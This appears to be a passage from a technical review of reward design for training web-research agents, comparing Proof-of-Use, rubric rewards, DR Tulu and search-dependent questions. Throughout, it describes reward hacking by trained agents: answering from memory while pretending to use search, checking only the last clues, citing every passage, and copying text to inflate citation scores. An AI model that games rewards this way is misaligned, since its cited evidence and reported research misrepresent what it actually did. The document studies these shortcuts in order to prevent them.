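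Further runs changed one part of the reward at a time. Without the answer-support reward, training became unstable and often collapsed late. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the model learned more slowly and levelled off lower than with the moving mix. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. The paper presents this as proof that the evidence-sensitivity reward works, but the improvement may just come from averaging two tests, which is less noisy than using one.

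None of these scores measures tool-call hacking directly, because a more accurate agent may still ignore its evidence on questions it can answer from memory. A direct test would ask both agents the same questions and measure the share of each agent's answers that change when the evidence changes.

### Tying each required fact to the answer

An agent can also answer correctly after researching only part of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found that agents trained with an outcome reward tended to search for the last few facts in a long question and leave the other conditions unchecked. Their method therefore rewards the agent for documenting every fact the question requires.

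Before training, a language model splits each question into short factual statements with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the singer who launched a certain perfume in September 2004. It splits into three statements:

1. [perfume] came out in September 2004.
2. [singer] is behind [perfume].
3. [singer] was born in [city].

A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then checks the agent's final response in this order:

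1. It looks for the name that the response gives to each placeholder. A statement counts only if the response names everything in it.
2. It collects what the agent saw on the pages that the response cites, and decides whether that text supports each completed statement.
3. Software starts from the final answer and follows shared names from one supported statement to the next. Statements that it can't reach don't count.

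The last check catches statements that are supported but not connected to the answer. If the response names a perfume from 2004 and the city of McComb but never the singer, statement 1 may be fully supported, but nothing connects it to the answer, so any other perfume from that month would have worked as well.

The *rubric reward* $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass all three checks. It enters the total reward only if the answer is correct:

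$$R = R_o\left[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{R_r}{\max_j R_{r,j}}\right]$$

Here $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the maximum is taken over the rollouts for the same question. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3. The values in the table hold if the best rollout in the group documented all three statements.

| Rollout | Statements that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a source for the whole chain | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
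| Correct, with a source for the singer's birthplace only | 1 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Correct, without citations | 0 of 3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, with any number of citations | Any | 0 |

A correct but undocumented answer still gets most of the reward, and on hard questions the missing documentation may carry no penalty. If only one rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's rescaling gives it the same advantage whether its reward is 0.7 or 1.0. The rubric reward therefore affects training only on questions where at least two rollouts are correct and differ in how well they document the answer. A lucky guess on a very difficult question gets the same reinforcement as it would under a plain outcome reward.

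### What the rubric reward changed

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, first on example rollouts by a larger model and then with GRPO. For GRPO, they used either the outcome reward or the combined reward and limited each rollout to 64,000 tokens. They tested the agents on four benchmarks of hard web-research questions, once with the same token limit and once with double that limit. The table gives average accuracy.

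| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Outcome reward | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Outcome and rubric reward | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward improved both models' scores at the token limit used in training. When the limit was doubled, both scored slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, because they had hardly learned to use the extra tokens. The number of tool calls supports this explanation. It fell early under both rewards, as the agents learned to stay within the limit. Under the outcome reward it then rose slightly and fell again, while under the combined reward it kept rising.

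Zhang and colleagues also compared the three 30-billion-parameter agents on questions they had all solved in BrowseComp, one of the four benchmarks. These questions contained 10.1 statements on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements fully named | Also supported | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
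| Outcome and rubric reward | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The outcome reward made correct answers less well documented than before, a sign of a shortcut that accuracy alone can't reveal. The rubric reward reversed the trend, but even then only about half of the required facts had a complete chain of evidence. This comparison uses the same kind of score as the training reward. DeepResearch Bench is a more independent test, in which agents write long reports and a different model grades them. The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 42.0 on it with the combined reward and 39.3 with the outcome reward.

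The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter agent's results when Zhang and colleagues changed parts of the method, again averaged over the four benchmarks at 128,000 tokens.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method, α = 0.3 | 36.6% |
| α = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Without the check for names | 34.3% |
| Without the check for connection to the answer | 31.9% |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |
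| Outcome reward only (α = 0) | 28.7% |

Removing the connection check eliminated more than half of the gain over the outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent then learned to find things that fit single statements but were unrelated to its answer. Removing the check for names caused a smaller loss, which could partly be due to chance.

Rewarding wrong answers for good documentation hurt performance the most, and the agent did worse than with the outcome reward alone. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question fail. Four exceed the token limit and earn 0, and the other four give wrong answers with sources and earn 0.3 each. GRPO then reinforces each of the four wrong answers with an advantage of +1. This happens often on hard questions, especially early in training.

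Proof-of-Use rewards well-documented wrong answers, but its agent improved anyway. One likely reason is that the agent could answer most of its training questions. Such an agent usually has a correct rollout in each group, and that rollout gets a higher reward than a wrong one with equally good declarations. On questions as hard as BrowseComp's, where accuracy stayed under 25%, a team should give the evidence reward only when the answer is correct.

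### Claims without a citation

The rubric reward works because every training question has a known list of required facts. A long report has no such list, so the checker has to judge the citations the agent chose to give. If the checker scores only those citations, the agent can cite a single safe claim and leave the rest unsourced.

To prevent this, the checker must also count claims that need a citation and lack one. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they follow. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. The table shows both measures, and their combined F1 score, for hypothetical answers with ten claims that need a source.

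| Behaviour | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites nothing | 0 by rule | 0 | 0 |
| Cites two safe claims correctly | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| One citation per claim, eight of them correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cites all 15 retrieved passages after every claim, nine claims supported by one passage each | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Recall and precision limit what an agent gains by citing little or citing everything, respectively, but neither prevents it from scoring well with a very short answer. An answer that makes one claim and cites it correctly has an F1 of 1, so the reward also needs a measure of how fully the answer covers the question.

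Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) combined such a measure with a citation reward in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write long, cited answers to open research questions. Most of the model's reward comes from a rubric, and smaller rewards encourage correct format, searching, and citations that support the relevant claims.

The rubric changes during training. It starts with criteria that a language model writes after searching the web for the question. At every step, that model compares several of the policy's answers and the passages behind them, then adds new criteria. Some reward useful knowledge that only some answers contain. Others penalise bad behaviour the policy has learned, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. The method drops added criteria on which all answers score the same and keeps those on which scores vary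 most.

This lets the developer respond to a new trick without having to predict it, but only if the model that writes the criteria detects the trick. If every answer in a group has the fault to the same degree, the criterion for that fault doesn't separate them and drops out, although GRPO could not have learned from it in that group anyway.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning |
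|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (health) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general reports) | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The largest gain is on ScholarQA-CS2, which scores citation precision and recall along with other qualities. This is consistent with the citation reward helping, but the changing rubric and the other rewards contributed to the same totals. Comparisons with other open agents are weaker evidence of the reward's effect. The best of them scored 46.5 on ScholarQA-CS2, partly because none of them wrote citations, so their citation scores were 0.

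### Questions that memory cannot answer

A developer can also keep the reward unchanged and train the policy on questions it can't answer from memory. Ignoring the evidence then leads to a wrong answer, so even a plain outcome reward discourages it.

Zhang and colleagues used DeepDive, an open set of such questions that includes 2,234 for reinforcement learning. Its developers generated the questions automatically by taking random walks through a knowledge graph and then disguising the names of the entities. A question about the perfume Curious might describe it as "a fragrance that a singer launched in the autumn of 2004". Even if the policy has learned everything about the singer, it may still have to search to work out which singer this is.

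Disguise alone doesn't guarantee that the policy needs the search, so the questions still need testing. One test is to have the policy answer each question repeatedly with search switched off and to remove those it gets right. The table shows that a few attempts are not enough.

| Chance of being right from memory | Question survives 4 attempts | Question survives 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 44% |
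| 20% | 41% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | Below 0.1% |

The filter also keeps every question that nobody can answer, including those with a wrong reference answer. The developer should therefore run the questions again with search switched on and keep only those that the model answers correctly at least once. To confirm that these correct answers depend on the evidence, the developer can remove the supporting passages from the index and check that the model no longer answers correctly.

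A question can require a search and still let the agent ignore some of the clues. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the outcome reward searched but often used only the last few clues. If the final clue identifies the answer, the agent has no reason to check the others. The developer can find such questions by deleting one clue at a time and seeing whether the agent's answer stays correct.

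An agent may also stop needing search for a question during training, because a policy that sees the same question repeatedly may remember its answer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, went through their questions three times. The test without search should therefore be repeated during training, on the current policy. The training set should also include some questions the agent can answer without searching, so that it can learn when search is unnecessary.

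### Three cheap strategies against each design

A designer can compare these remedies by calculating what the laziest strategies would earn. In the table, three agents answer from memory. The first doesn't search, the second searches but cites nothing, and the third searches and cites every passage it retrieved. The last column shows an agent that reads the passages, cites the ones that support its answer, and answers correctly. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the answer from memory is correct and the second if it is wrong.

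| Reward | No search | Search and ignore | Cite everything | Read and cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus 0.1 for searching | 1.0 / 0 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Proof-of-Use, early in training | 0.02 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Proof-of-Use, late in training | 0.32 / 0 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Correctness plus rubric reward | 0.7 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 |

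The Proof-of-Use figures are based on the weights from the earlier example and two assumptions. Evidence sensitivity is 0.7 for the agent that reads and 0 for the others, and the support score is 0 when an agent cites nothing or answers wrongly from memory. In the rubric row, the agent that cites everything also names all the required entities, and the retrieved pages happen to support them.

A bonus for searching gives an agent that can answer from memory no reason to read the results. Proof-of-Use distinguishes reading the evidence from pretending to read it, but it still awards a third of a point for well-formatted declarations when the agent ignored the evidence and answered wrongly. The rubric reward gives no extra credit for an empty search.

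Both designs are still vulnerable to agents that cite everything. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages for this reason, but their agents cited only about four, so an agent could add many more before reaching the cap. In Proof-of-Use, an agent that judges each result honestly and then cites all of its passages would receive the full 0.90, because extra citations are not penalized and can only help the support score. Multiplying the evidence reward by citation precision would fix this, but neither study tried it.

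Search-dependent questions differ from the other remedies because they move an agent from the left number in each cell to the right one. When they are combined with the rubric reward, all three low-effort strategies earn nothing. With the search bonus or Proof-of-Use, an agent that searches and ignores the results still gets some reward on every question, so search-dependent questions alone would not make those rewards safe from gaming.
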